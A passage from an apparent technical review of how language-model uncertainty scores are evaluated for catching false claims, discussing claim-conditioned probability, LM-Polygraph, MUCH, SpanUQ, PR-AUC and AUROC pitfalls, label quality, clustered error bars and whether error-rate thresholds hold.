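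MSP would use 0.50, which treats the chance of mentioning the month as doubt about the year. Differences in wording don't lower the score either. Suppose the model is about to report Curie's death and gives "died" a probability of 0.6, "passed" (as in "passed away") 0.3, and "received", which would start a different fact, 0.1. The calculation adds the probabilities of "died" and "passed" because they have the same meaning, and it leaves out "received", so the result is 0.9/0.9, or 1.

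The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of these values over its words. Function words such as "in" count as 1. If "Marie Curie" and "born" also get 1, the uncertainty of the birth-year claim is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. With invented scores for the other four claims, the result for the sentence might look like this:

| Claim about Marie Curie | Label | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | supported | 0.05 |
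| Born in 1867 | supported | 0.29 |
| Shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | supported | 0.10 |
| Died in Paris | unsupported | 0.25 |
| Died in 1934 | supported | 0.02 |

The false claim is more uncertain than three of the four true ones, so AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.2 would flag the place of death, but also the correct year of birth.

The method works best when a model's probability is split between specific values. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that the author Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958, instead of October 2, and the claim had an uncertainty of 0.82. But "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators judged false, had an uncertainty of only 0.14, and the true claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute had the maximum uncertainty of 1.

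Leaving out unrelated alternatives can also hide a model's uncertainty. If "1867" had a probability of 0.02 and words about other facts had the remaining 0.98, the method would return 1, although such a low probability of giving the year may mean that the model hasn't learned it. Each probability also depends on the text already written. After writing something false, a model may assign high probabilities to claims that build on the error, so those claims can look reliable.

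AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when Fadeeva's group gave the language-inference model everything in the sentence up to the word being compared, instead of only the words belonging to the claim. The longer text made the model less sensitive to the changed word, so it judged too many alternatives to have the same meaning. With no context, AUROC was 0.64. Agnimo and colleagues used a version without context, so their results for claim-conditioned probability on whole answers may slightly understate the original method's performance. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an 8% increase in running time over MSP, excluding the splitting and mapping of claims. *MUCH* (2025), a newer multilingual claim dataset, reports that its adaptation of the method added about 124% to generation time.

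### PR-AUC depends on how many claims are false

PR-AUC combines precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, with recall, the share of false claims that the system flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, or roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. In the Curie example, the only false claim has the second-highest uncertainty, so the system must flag two claims to catch it. Precision is then 1/2, and so is PR-AUC when computed as average precision.

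A score that orders claims at random has a precision of about 0.2 at every threshold if 20% of claims are false. The chance level of PR-AUC is therefore the share of false claims, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) states for classifiers in general. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the relation for any threshold. If π is the share of false claims and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims flagged, then:

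precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a score's false-alarm rate is always the cube of its recall, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The threshold that catches half of the false claims then also flags one in eight true claims. The table shows results for sets of 1,000 claims with different shares of false ones. The middle columns use that threshold, while PR-AUC summarizes all thresholds.

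| Claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 119 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 300 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The score separates true claims from false ones equally well in every row, yet its PR-AUC ranges from 0.31 to 0.84. Subtracting the chance level leaves 0.26, 0.35 and 0.24, so the values are still not comparable. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) points out that even the worst possible score has a PR-AUC above zero. A score that ranks every true claim as more doubtful than every false one has a PR-AUC of 0.11 when 20% of claims are false and 0.39 when 60% are.

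*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating recall and the false-alarm rate, then recalculating precision for the share of positives expected in use. When flagging false claims, this works only if those in the new texts are about as easy to detect as those in the test texts.

Results also depend on whether a score is used to find inaccurate sentences or accurate ones. In *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), people labelled 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, and 73% were at least partly inaccurate. A random score would therefore have a PR-AUC of about 0.73 for finding inaccurate sentences and 0.27 for finding accurate ones. A score based on the least likely token was better than the average log-probability at finding inaccurate sentences (0.88 against 0.83) but worse at finding accurate ones (0.50 against 0.54).

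### Results in four languages

The table gives LM-Polygraph's main claim-level results. Each cell in the last three columns shows AUROC followed by PR-AUC for finding unsupported claims.

| Language and model | Claims | Unsupported | Claim-conditioned probability | MSP | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 2,499 | 20.5% | 0.74, 0.46 | 0.65, 0.33 | 0.62, 0.30 |
| English, Jais 13B | 1,100 | 16.7% | 0.68, 0.47 | 0.65, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.30 |
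| Arabic, Jais 13B | 1,031 | 17.4% | 0.73, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.16 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 3,104 | 58.6% | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.74 | 0.64, 0.75 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 2,703 | 20.0% | 0.61, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.17 | 0.61, 0.25 |

Claim-conditioned probability does best everywhere except in Chinese, where it ties with P(True). On Mistral's biographies, it beats MSP by 0.09 in AUROC. This is a clear improvement, but a PR-AUC of 0.46 means that, averaged over all levels of recall, more than half of the flagged claims would be supported.

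The highest PR-AUC in the table, 0.80 for Russian, is unimpressive because chance is 0.59 there, and the AUROC is lower than for English or Arabic. In Chinese, MSP is close to useless on both metrics. These rows can't show that a method works better in one language than another, because Russian and Chinese were each tested with their own model.

In biographies Jais generated in English and Arabic, claim-conditioned probability has a higher AUROC in Arabic but a much higher PR-AUC in English. The share of unsupported claims was nearly the same in both languages, so it can't explain the difference. Probably more of the most uncertain claims were false in English, which matters more for PR-AUC, while the remaining claims were ranked better in Arabic. An operator who can check only a few claims would therefore prefer the English result.

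Fadeeva and colleagues had earlier tested the method on biographies from a Mistral model of the same size, with labels from FActScore's automatic checker. Its AUROC was 0.66, against 0.59 for MSP. Its lead over MSP is similar, but both values are lower, perhaps because the labels were less accurate. AUROC also fell for every method as they included later sentences. Models tend to begin with well-known facts, and their later claims are less reliable.

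The benchmark compares only six claim-level scores, none of which uses repeated sampling. For each GPT-3 sentence, Manakul and colleagues sampled 20 new passages and asked another model whether each passage supported the sentence. This method had a PR-AUC of 0.93 for detecting inaccurate sentences, compared with 0.88 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. They did not test claim-conditioned probability, so neither study shows whether it works better than sampling for checking claims.

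### How far to trust the labels

To check GPT-4's labels, Vashurin and colleagues had three people label a sample of claims in each language.

| Language | Claims checked | Unsupported | GPT-4's accuracy | Accuracy if every claim is called supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 16.5% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 132 | 28.3% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 275 | 15.6% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 100 | 35.0% | 0.89 | 0.65 |

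In English, the published accuracy and F1 imply that GPT-4 missed two of the 16 unsupported claims and rejected no supported ones. This is a good result, but from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 93% to 99% for accuracy and about 64% to 97% for the share of unsupported claims that GPT-4 catches. Both intervals treat the claims as independent, so they are too narrow if several claims came from the same biography.

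The sample is therefore enough to rule out very poor English labels, but not to compare two confidence scores. With 16 unsupported claims and 81 supported ones, an AUROC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.075, nearly as large as claim-conditioned probability's lead over MSP. The sample also can't show whether GPT-4 makes more mistakes on claims with unusually high or low uncertainty, a pattern that could favour one score over another.

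Label errors may also explain some of the differences between languages. Suppose 20% of claims are false and a score's true AUROC is 0.80. The measured AUROC is 0.78 if GPT-4 mislabels a random 2% of both true and false claims, and 0.69 if it mislabels 11%. A score that worked equally well in every language could therefore appear to work better in English.

In the Russian check, people found 43 of the 275 sampled claims (15.6%) unsupported, while GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of the full Russian set unsupported. At GPT-4's rate, a random sample of that size should contain about 161 unsupported claims, and Vashurin and colleagues do not explain the difference. The published F1 for finding unsupported claims is 0.80, but with 43 such claims and an accuracy of 0.89 it could be at most 0.75. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers computed them differently from their description. The sample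 is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the labels behind the Russian results.

Vashurin and colleagues also do not describe giving GPT-4 a source to consult. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own biographies, and its F1 for finding unsupported facts rose from 0.25 to 0.80 when they supplied Wikipedia passages. Passages would probably help GPT-4 less, because it is a stronger model and the people in the benchmark are famous. Without a source, though, GPT-4 could accept a misconception that it shares with the model under test.

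Even a checker that can consult a source may label individual claims poorly. Min and colleagues report that their automatic system estimates the overall share of supported facts with an error below 2%, but a checker that wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones would still get this share right. For ChatGPT's biographies, the best version of the system estimated that Wikipedia supported 58.7% of the facts, close to the 58.3% that people found, yet its F1 for finding the unsupported facts was only 0.71.

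Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of the checker in which ChatGPT reads passages from Wikipedia. It was right on 77% of about 100 English claims that people had also labelled, while calling every claim supported would have been right on 70%. Measured against the human labels, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78 and the checker 0.72. They concluded that uncertainty scores can compete with fact-checking tools that use outside sources. However, the comparison favours the uncertainty score, because the checker gave only yes-or-no labels and could not rank claims within either group. With so few claims, the standard error is also about 0.055, nearly as large as the 0.06 difference between the AUROCs.

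### Claims that drop out

The evaluation excludes some claims. About 5% have no matching tokens, because GPT-4 declines to pick out the words or returns words that are not in the biography. Vashurin and colleagues also discard claims labeled "unknown", which make up as much as 8% of the total. Together, the two steps can remove about one claim in eight.

Leaving out these claims could bias the results, because they may differ from the rest. GPT-4 probably answers "unknown" more often for obscure facts, which the model under test may also get wrong more often. A claim that cannot be mapped to tokens also has no token-based score, so a deployed system could not flag it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false and 50 cannot be mapped, 20 of them false. The system could then flag at most 180 of the 200 false claims at any threshold, but recall calculated only on the mapped claims could still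 be 100%.

Mistakes in splitting are harder to see. The human check in LM-Polygraph covers the labels but not the splitting. When people revised the facts that InstructGPT had extracted for Min and colleagues, they split 18% further and merged 34%. If GPT-4 left "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim, an error in either the place or the year would make it false, and its score would reflect uncertainty about both. If GPT-4 stated the same fact twice, that fact would count twice. Any statement it failed to extract would be missing from the test.

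Some claims labelled "unsupported" are true. Min and colleagues searched the web to check 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people, none of which Wikipedia supported, and found that three were true. Some claims also make sense only if an earlier claim is true. If a biography wrongly says that an actor appeared in a show and then describes the show, the description may be accurate but does not belong in the biography. Min's annotators labelled such claims "irrelevant", which is not one of LM-Polygraph's three labels.

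LM-Polygraph also covers only famous people, so it does not show how well the scores would work for obscure people, where errors are most common. In Min and colleagues' study, Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people and 16% of its claims about the most obscure.

### Scoring another model's text

Manakul and colleagues used human labels for text that GPT-3 had already written. They tested GPT-3's own token probabilities and the probabilities that other models, called proxies, assigned to the same text. A proxy could help when the original model's probabilities are unavailable. The table shows how well the average negative log-probability from four models identified inaccurate sentences, and how closely it followed human ratings of whole passages.

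| Source of the probabilities | PR-AUC for inaccurate sentences | Correlation with passage ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, which wrote the text | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.69 | −0.32 |
| OPT 30B | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| Random order | 0.73 | – |

Two of the proxies did worse than random ordering. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models have different writing styles, so a proxy may give a low probability to an ordinary phrase in GPT-3's style. Its score then partly measures how much that style differs from its own. A proxy may also have learned the correct fact when GPT-3 had not, or the reverse. Entropy did better than log-probability and reached a PR-AUC of 0.81 with LLaMA, so a proxy can still be useful. A proxy's poor result does not show that the same score would fail on text the proxy generated itself.

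For this reason, Fadeeva and colleagues and later Vashurin and colleagues let each model write its own biographies. But LM-Polygraph then needs new labels for each model and relies on GPT-4 to provide them, whereas Manakul and colleagues could reuse one set of human labels for every score they tried.

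## Claim tests on more languages, newer models and human labels

In the claim-level part of LM-Polygraph, GPT-4 splits each biography into claims, matches each claim to its tokens and labels it. Three later tests each change a different part of this procedure. *MUCH* (November 2025) replaces the GPT-4 splitter with fixed rules. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares more ways of scoring claims, on newer models. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checks a trained score against human labels.

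### Splitting answers by rule

The questions in *MUCH* come from an earlier dataset with about 200 factual questions in each of English, French, Spanish and German. Every question is paired with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. Four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered every question at two sampling temperatures, producing 6,448 answers. The prompt included an instruction to be concise, so the answers average only about 25 tokens. *MUCH* also includes the raw scores of the 24 most likely tokens at each position, so researchers can test a new token-based confidence score without running the models again.

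The splitter starts a new claim at every punctuation mark or stopword (a common word such as "in" or "was"), but several in a row start only one claim. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" becomes "Marie Curie", "was born", "in Warsaw" and "in 1867". Splitting the whole dataset takes six seconds, about 0.2% of the estimated time the models needed to write it. Using a language model to rewrite every claim takes at least as much computation as writing the original answer. The rules also give the same split every time, and each claim consists of the model's own tokens, so none is dropped for failing to match the original text.

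The disadvantage is that many pieces are not full claims. "In 1867" is true or false only in context, and "was born" can hardly be false. Such pieces still count as true claims. This probably makes the test easier, because models tend to give high probability to words that repeat the question or complete a stock phrase. An AUROC from this dataset is therefore not directly comparable with one for self-contained claims.

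GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every claim separately, using extracts from the Wikipedia page. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims, which left 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims. Two people then labelled 200 of the remaining answers. Corrected for chance, their agreement with the automatic labels was 0.82 and 0.85, and their agreement with each other was 0.92. In a sample taken before the filtering, their agreement with each other was only 0.80.

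The labels are therefore good, but partly because the filter removed the difficult cases. It also tended to remove long answers. The discarded answers had about 8.5 claims each, compared with 4.3 for those kept, as expected when one disagreement removes a whole answer. If two graders disagree on a random 5% of claims, an answer with four claims has an 81% chance of being kept, and one with twelve has a 54% chance.

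The table shows how existing methods performed. SAR here uses only its token weights, and token probability is MSP computed on the claim's tokens.

| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC | Extra time, relative to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.77 | 0.64 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.75 | 0.60 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.5% |

The chance level of PR-AUC is roughly 0.30, because about 60% of the answers contain a false claim and about half the claims in those answers are false. Claim-conditioned probability leads token probability by 0.04 in AUROC, less than half its lead on Mistral's English biographies in LM-Polygraph. One reason may be that the pieces are so short that the researchers had to give the method's language-inference model eight tokens of context on either side for them to make sense. Another may be that this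 model was trained for English, as the method did especially poorly in Spanish.

Even the best score, claim-conditioned probability, misses most false claims when false alarms have to be rare. It catches 48% of them at a threshold that flags 10% of the true claims, and only 23.5% at a threshold where 80% of the flagged claims are false.

### Four ways to score a claim from text alone

Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The answers averaged 22 to 32 claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. All the scores compared can be computed without access to the model's internal signals.

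The simplest method samples ten new answers to the same prompt. A language-inference model estimates how strongly each new answer implies the claim, and the claim's score is the average of these estimates. A variant scores the claim by how little the new answers contradict it. A new answer that doesn't mention the claim lowers the first score but not the second. Scoring by support worked better for every model on both datasets, which suggests that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in most answers than if it appears in only one.

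Graph methods also split the new answers into claims, merge the distinct claims into one list, and link each claim to every answer that implies it. One such method, closeness centrality, gives a high score to a claim that is only a few links from everything else in the graph. A claim that many answers support is one link from each of those answers and two links from their other claims.

The third method, from Farquhar and colleagues, is to turn each claim into a question and compare answers to it (six here). The fourth is to ask the model how likely the claim is to be correct, with six possible replies from "no chance" to "almost certain".

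The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, using one representative score from each family. "Science" includes the mountains.

| Score | Claims, biographies | Claims, science | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | – | – |
| Questions, no contradiction | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.56–0.63 |
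| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.53–0.64 |

For claims, support from new answers was never more than 0.01 behind the best method. It also needs far fewer extra generations than the methods that scored closest to it. For an answer with 25 claims, the formulas from Bouchard and colleagues give about 11 extra generations, compared with 31 for the graph methods and 176 for the question method. Using more than five new answers usually added less than 0.01 to AUROC.

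The question method does badly on claims because very small claims make poor questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of a claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a question about her profession has several correct answers. A question based on the whole sentence can ask for the full list. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with larger units of text.

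Most scores did worse on sentences than on claims, but the two tests use different labels. A sentence contains about five claims, and one unsupported claim should make the whole sentence count as wrong. Sentences are also harder to grade. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Noisier labels would lower AUROC even if the scores were equally good.

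The study appears to compute PR-AUC with correct claims as the positive class, so PR-AUC tends to be higher for models that make fewer errors. On the biographies, support from new answers has a PR-AUC of 0.90 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more accurate GPT-4o, but its AUROC is 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.72 for GPT-4o.

Removing claims with low confidence scores can still improve a text considerably. When Bouchard and colleagues cut the half of the claims with the lowest scores from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of supported claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

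### Calibration and thresholds on the newer models

Few of these scores can be used as probabilities. Support from new answers had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science. PageRank, another graph score, had an ECE of 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies despite an AUROC of 0.77. PageRank values sum to one across the graph, so each is close to zero, even for claims that are almost certainly true.

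A score can also be much better calibrated for one model than another. On biographies, the variant based on avoiding contradiction had an ECE of 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama 4. But it ranked Llama 4's claims better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o.

The ECE of 0.61 is strange, though. About 69% of Llama 4's claims were supported, so even a score of 1 for every claim would give an ECE of only 0.31. Many of the scores must therefore have been far too low. The Brier score of 0.62 also suggests this, since it is close to the 0.69 that a score of zero for every claim would give. Such low scores are surprising because the method lowers a claim's score only when other answers contradict it. On the science questions, the same variant had similar ECEs for the two models, 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama 4. The 0.61 may come from a processing error, so it is weak evidence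 about Llama 4.

A method can have low calibration error and still be poor at separating true sentences from false ones. For sentences, a question method that counts exactly matching answers had the lowest ECE in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.64.

Bouchard and colleagues also tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on the other. For Llama 4's claims, the F1 for identifying supported claims fell by at most 0.028, and they conclude that thresholds transfer well. But with a threshold taken from the other dataset, support from new answers had an F1 of 0.81 on biographies and 0.83 on science, which is no better than accepting every claim (about 0.81 and 0.85).

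### Training on disagreement and testing on human labels

SpanUQ, by Zhang and colleagues, is a probe with about 25 million parameters. It reads a model's hidden states, marks spans of text that each express one checkable piece of information, and gives each span an uncertainty score. It adds less than 3% to generation time.

To create training labels, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to each prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide whether each answer supported a span, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the answers that supported or contradicted the span, calculated without any outside source. If nine answers support a span, three contradict it and eight don't mention it, the label is 3/12, or 0.25.

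On new prompts for Qwen3-14B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 against automatic labels of the same kind. Part of that score could come from learning the labels' faults. If the model repeats a misconception in all 20 answers, the label is zero, and the probe scores well by rating the false statement as certain. Human labels count the same statement as an error, so a probe that had learned only the automatic labels' faults would do badly against them.

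Zhang and colleagues had five people label 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B's answers, checking each one against an outside source. The labelers had not seen the automatic labels, and the probe was not trained on the human labels. The table shows the error rate among the spans left after the system withholds the most uncertain ones.

| Score | All spans kept | 80% kept | 60% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
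| SpanUQ | 18.6% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Simpler probe, given the correct spans | 18.6% | 12.8% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| Token entropy | 18.6% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 18.6% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Stated confidence | 18.6% | 16.4% | 15.0% | 13.5% |

Withholding the most uncertain 20% of the 2,000 spans removes about 204 of the 372 errors, along with about 196 correct spans. About 168 errors remain among the other 1,600. The published PRR of 0.59 matches a calculation that assumes a perfect ordering has an AURC of zero. With this many errors, the lowest possible AURC is about 0.019, and using that value instead would raise the PRR to about 0.65.

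The automatic labels used for training miss many of the errors that people found. People judged 8.6% of the spans with an automatic label below 0.5 to be wrong, which is about 147 errors, or 40% of the total. Still, removing the 20% of spans most likely to be wrong according to these labels would leave an error rate of about 6.5%, compared with 10.5% for the probe. I estimated the 6.5% from the error rates that Zhang and colleagues give for five ranges of the label. Sorting spans this way would require generating 20 extra answers and checking every span against each of them.

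SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method of Manakul and colleagues, looks much worse under the human labels. Its AUROC was 0.81 under the automatic labels, compared with 0.60 for token entropy, but token entropy leaves fewer errors than SelfCheckGPT at every coverage level in the table when humans do the labeling. The automatic labels probably favored SelfCheckGPT because both measure disagreement among sampled answers. The version tested here gives a whole answer one score and copies it to every span, so its result doesn't show how well sampling works when each claim gets its own score.

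Only one person labelled each span in the human test, so there is no measure of how often people would disagree. The test covers one model and one training run, and that run's AUROC under the automatic labels was slightly higher than the average of five runs (0.939 compared with 0.930). Zhang and colleagues don't state whether all 2,000 spans came from answers that the probe had not seen in training.

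### Easy answers and hard answers

SelfCheckGPT's AUROC of 0.81 under the automatic labels is surprisingly high for a method that cannot distinguish between two spans in the same answer. To see how this can happen, suppose a model writes two biographies. The one about a famous person has nine true claims and one false, and the one about an obscure person has three true and seven false. A detector gives every claim in the first biography a confidence of 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.4.

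The 12 true claims and 8 false ones form 96 pairs of one true and one false claim. The detector correctly orders the 63 pairs that combine a true claim about the famous person with a false claim about the obscure one. It ties on the 30 pairs within a biography and gets the other three wrong. Since ties count as half, its AUROC is (63 + 15)/96, or 0.81, but it doesn't help a reader of either biography find the false claims.

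When a test has more answers, a smaller share of the pairs come from the same answer. If the test had 100 biographies of each kind, only 3,000 of the 960,000 pairs would come from the same biography, about 0.3%. The detector's AUROC would still be 0.81. A pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures how well a score ranks claims from different answers.

This may partly explain why the scores in Bouchard and colleagues' study did better on biographies than on science. They compared each answer's average claim score with the share of its claims that were supported. For scores based on support from new answers, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73 on biographies but only 0.09 to 0.50 on science. All the science topics have long Wikipedia articles, so the science answers probably vary less in difficulty, which leaves less to gain from telling easy answers from hard ones.

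To measure the ability to find errors within an answer, one can count only pairs made of a true and a false claim from the same answer:

within-answer AUROC = correctly ordered pairs from the same answer / all true–false pairs from the same answer

The detector in the example gets 0.5, because all these pairs are ties. Pooling the pairs this way gives a lot of weight to long answers with many errors. An answer with 20 true and 20 false claims contributes 400 pairs, while one with two of each contributes four. Computing AUROC for each answer and then averaging gives both answers the same weight, but the values for short answers are very noisy. Both methods exclude answers whose claims are all true or all false. In *MUCH*, about 40% of the answers have no false claim.

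Zhang and colleagues report that SpanUQ ranked the more uncertain span first in 94% of pairs from the same answer. They compared spans with high and low automatic labels, so the figure doesn't measure how often the probe ranks a statement people judge false above one they judge true.

The right measure depends on how people will use the flags. Someone who reads one biography and checks its three weakest claims needs scores that rank the claims within that biography well. The pooled figure also matters if an operator applies one threshold to thousands of answers, as in the earlier example of chemistry and geography questions.

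Long answers also weigh more in ordinary pooled results, because every claim counts equally. Biographies make up 10% of the test prompts in Zhang and colleagues' data but about 16% of the spans. To make each answer count equally, one can weight every claim by one divided by the number of claims in its answer.

### Error bars for claims that share an answer

Claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, profession and date of death wrong at once. The labelling rules can strengthen this link. In *MUCH*, if an answer names the wrong person and adds that person's birth date, both claims count as false, even if the date is correct. Splitting an answer into claims can also count one fact several times. The instructions Bouchard and colleagues used include an example that lists an astronaut's role, his role on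 Apollo 11 and his role on Apollo 11 in 1969 as three separate claims.

Their results suggest that errors cluster strongly within sentences. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were supported, and sentences had about five claims each. If errors were independent, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be fully correct, but the grader accepted 46% of sentences. Some of the difference comes from variation in sentence length and from grading sentences separately.

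Clustered claims carry less information than the same number of independent ones. For an estimate such as the share of false claims, survey statisticians use this approximation:

increase in variance = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, m is the number of claims per answer, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two claims from the same answer. LM-Polygraph's English test has 2,499 claims from 100 biographies, so m is about 25. If ρ were 0.2, the variance would be 5.8 times as large as for independent claims, and the error bars would be 2.4 times as wide. The test would be about as informative as 430 independent claims.

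AUROC also depends on how the scores cluster, so the simplest solution is to resample whole answers. For a test with 100 biographies, one draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each biography keeps all its claims. One computes the AUROC for each of, say, 2,000 such samples, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual claims would break up the clusters and usually make the interval too narrow.

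Comparing two scores means computing both on each resample and recording the difference. The interval for that difference is often narrower than one would expect from the two separate intervals, because a hard set of biographies tends to lower both scores. Leads of less than 0.01, like those of the graph methods over support from new answers, need this check before anyone treats them as real.

The answers are sometimes not independent either. Each question in *MUCH* had up to eight answers, two from each model, and several of them can share a misconception. The resampling should therefore draw from the roughly 800 questions and keep all the answers to each one together. The same method works for within-answer AUROC and for the error rate at 80% coverage.

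Zhang and colleagues trained SpanUQ with five random seeds for each model and tested every version on the same spans. For Qwen3-14B, the standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was 0.007. This measures how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it would vary with other questions.

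## Whether a promised error limit holds

An operator who promises that at most 5% of released answers will be wrong has to fix one threshold before the questions arrive. AURC and AUROC summarize the whole ranking, so neither shows whether a threshold that keeps the promise exists. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half of them correctly, and 80 of the answers, 68 right and 12 wrong, tie at a semantic entropy of zero. The other 120 answers, of which 88 are wrong, have higher entropies in random order. AUROC is a respectable 0.78, but no threshold comes near a 5% error rate, because the strictest one that releases anything releases all 80 tied answers, 15% of which are wrong, and a looser one mostly adds errors.

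### Entropy scores and a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral. The models answered 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical questions rewritten as open ones), and a language model judged the answers. For each model and question set, the researchers used about 700 questions for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. They chose the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate on the calibration questions did not exceed a given target.

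On TriviaQA, many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy near zero, including both right answers and errors that the model repeated in every sample. Phillips and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict correctness from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. The probe gave the tied answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. A second small classifier then combined the probe's output with an entropy score.

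To test whether thresholds deliver what they promise, the study uses target calibration error (TCE):

TCE = average over targets of |error rate among accepted test answers − target|

If targets of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to error rates of 14%, 19% and 33%, the gaps are 4, 1 and 3 points, and TCE is their average, about 0.027. Phillips and colleagues averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. An error rate 4 points below the target raises TCE as much as one 4 points above it, although only the second exceeds the promised limit. Each cell below gives AUROC and then TCE.

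| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.752, 0.215 | 0.752, 0.074 | 0.785, 0.057 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.844, 0.045 | 0.888, 0.063 | 0.910, 0.077 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 0.717, 0.197 | 0.709, 0.389 | 0.722, 0.389 |
| Gemma, MedicalQA | 0.701, 0.519 | 0.755, 0.657 | 0.789, 0.657 |
| Ministral, MedicalQA | 0.772, 0.196 | 0.569, 0.445 | 0.628, 0.532 |

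A good AUROC is no evidence that a particular target can be met. For Gemma on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the probe have the same AUROC, but semantic entropy has nearly three times the TCE. For Qwen on BioASQ, the combination has the best AUROC of the three but about twice the TCE of semantic entropy alone.

The largest TCE values need careful interpretation because the study uses the model's overall error rate when the system answers nothing. Gemma got 82.7% of the MedicalQA questions wrong, and the targets average 17.5%, so a system that always abstained would have a TCE of about 0.65. Six of the seven scores tested with Gemma on MedicalQA have a TCE of exactly 0.657, probably because no threshold was usable and the system released no answers. Qwen's TCE of 0.389 on BioASQ is also close to the 0.42 that constant abstention would give. A system that always abstains is useless but stays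 within its error limit, and TCE alone cannot distinguish it from one that releases too many errors.

Small gaps are also hard to interpret because sampling alone can produce them. If a threshold accepts 60 of 150 answers and 10% of such answers are wrong, chance moves the observed error rate by about 4 points in both the calibration set and the test set. That is enough to produce a TCE of about 0.04, so the rise from 0.045 to 0.077 for Qwen on TriviaQA may largely reflect chance.

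Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves both ranking and TCE. This fits their results for perplexity, a score that takes less compute than semantic entropy, where the probe lowered TCE in eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set. For semantic entropy, the probe lowered TCE in only five combinations and raised AUROC in only five (three with Qwen and two with Gemma). The probe seems to help most where a model often repeats its errors. It made results substantially worse for Ministral on MedicalQA, perhaps because the second classifier learned from probe outputs on the probe's own training questions, where those outputs look more reliable than they are.

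### How many answers a limit requires

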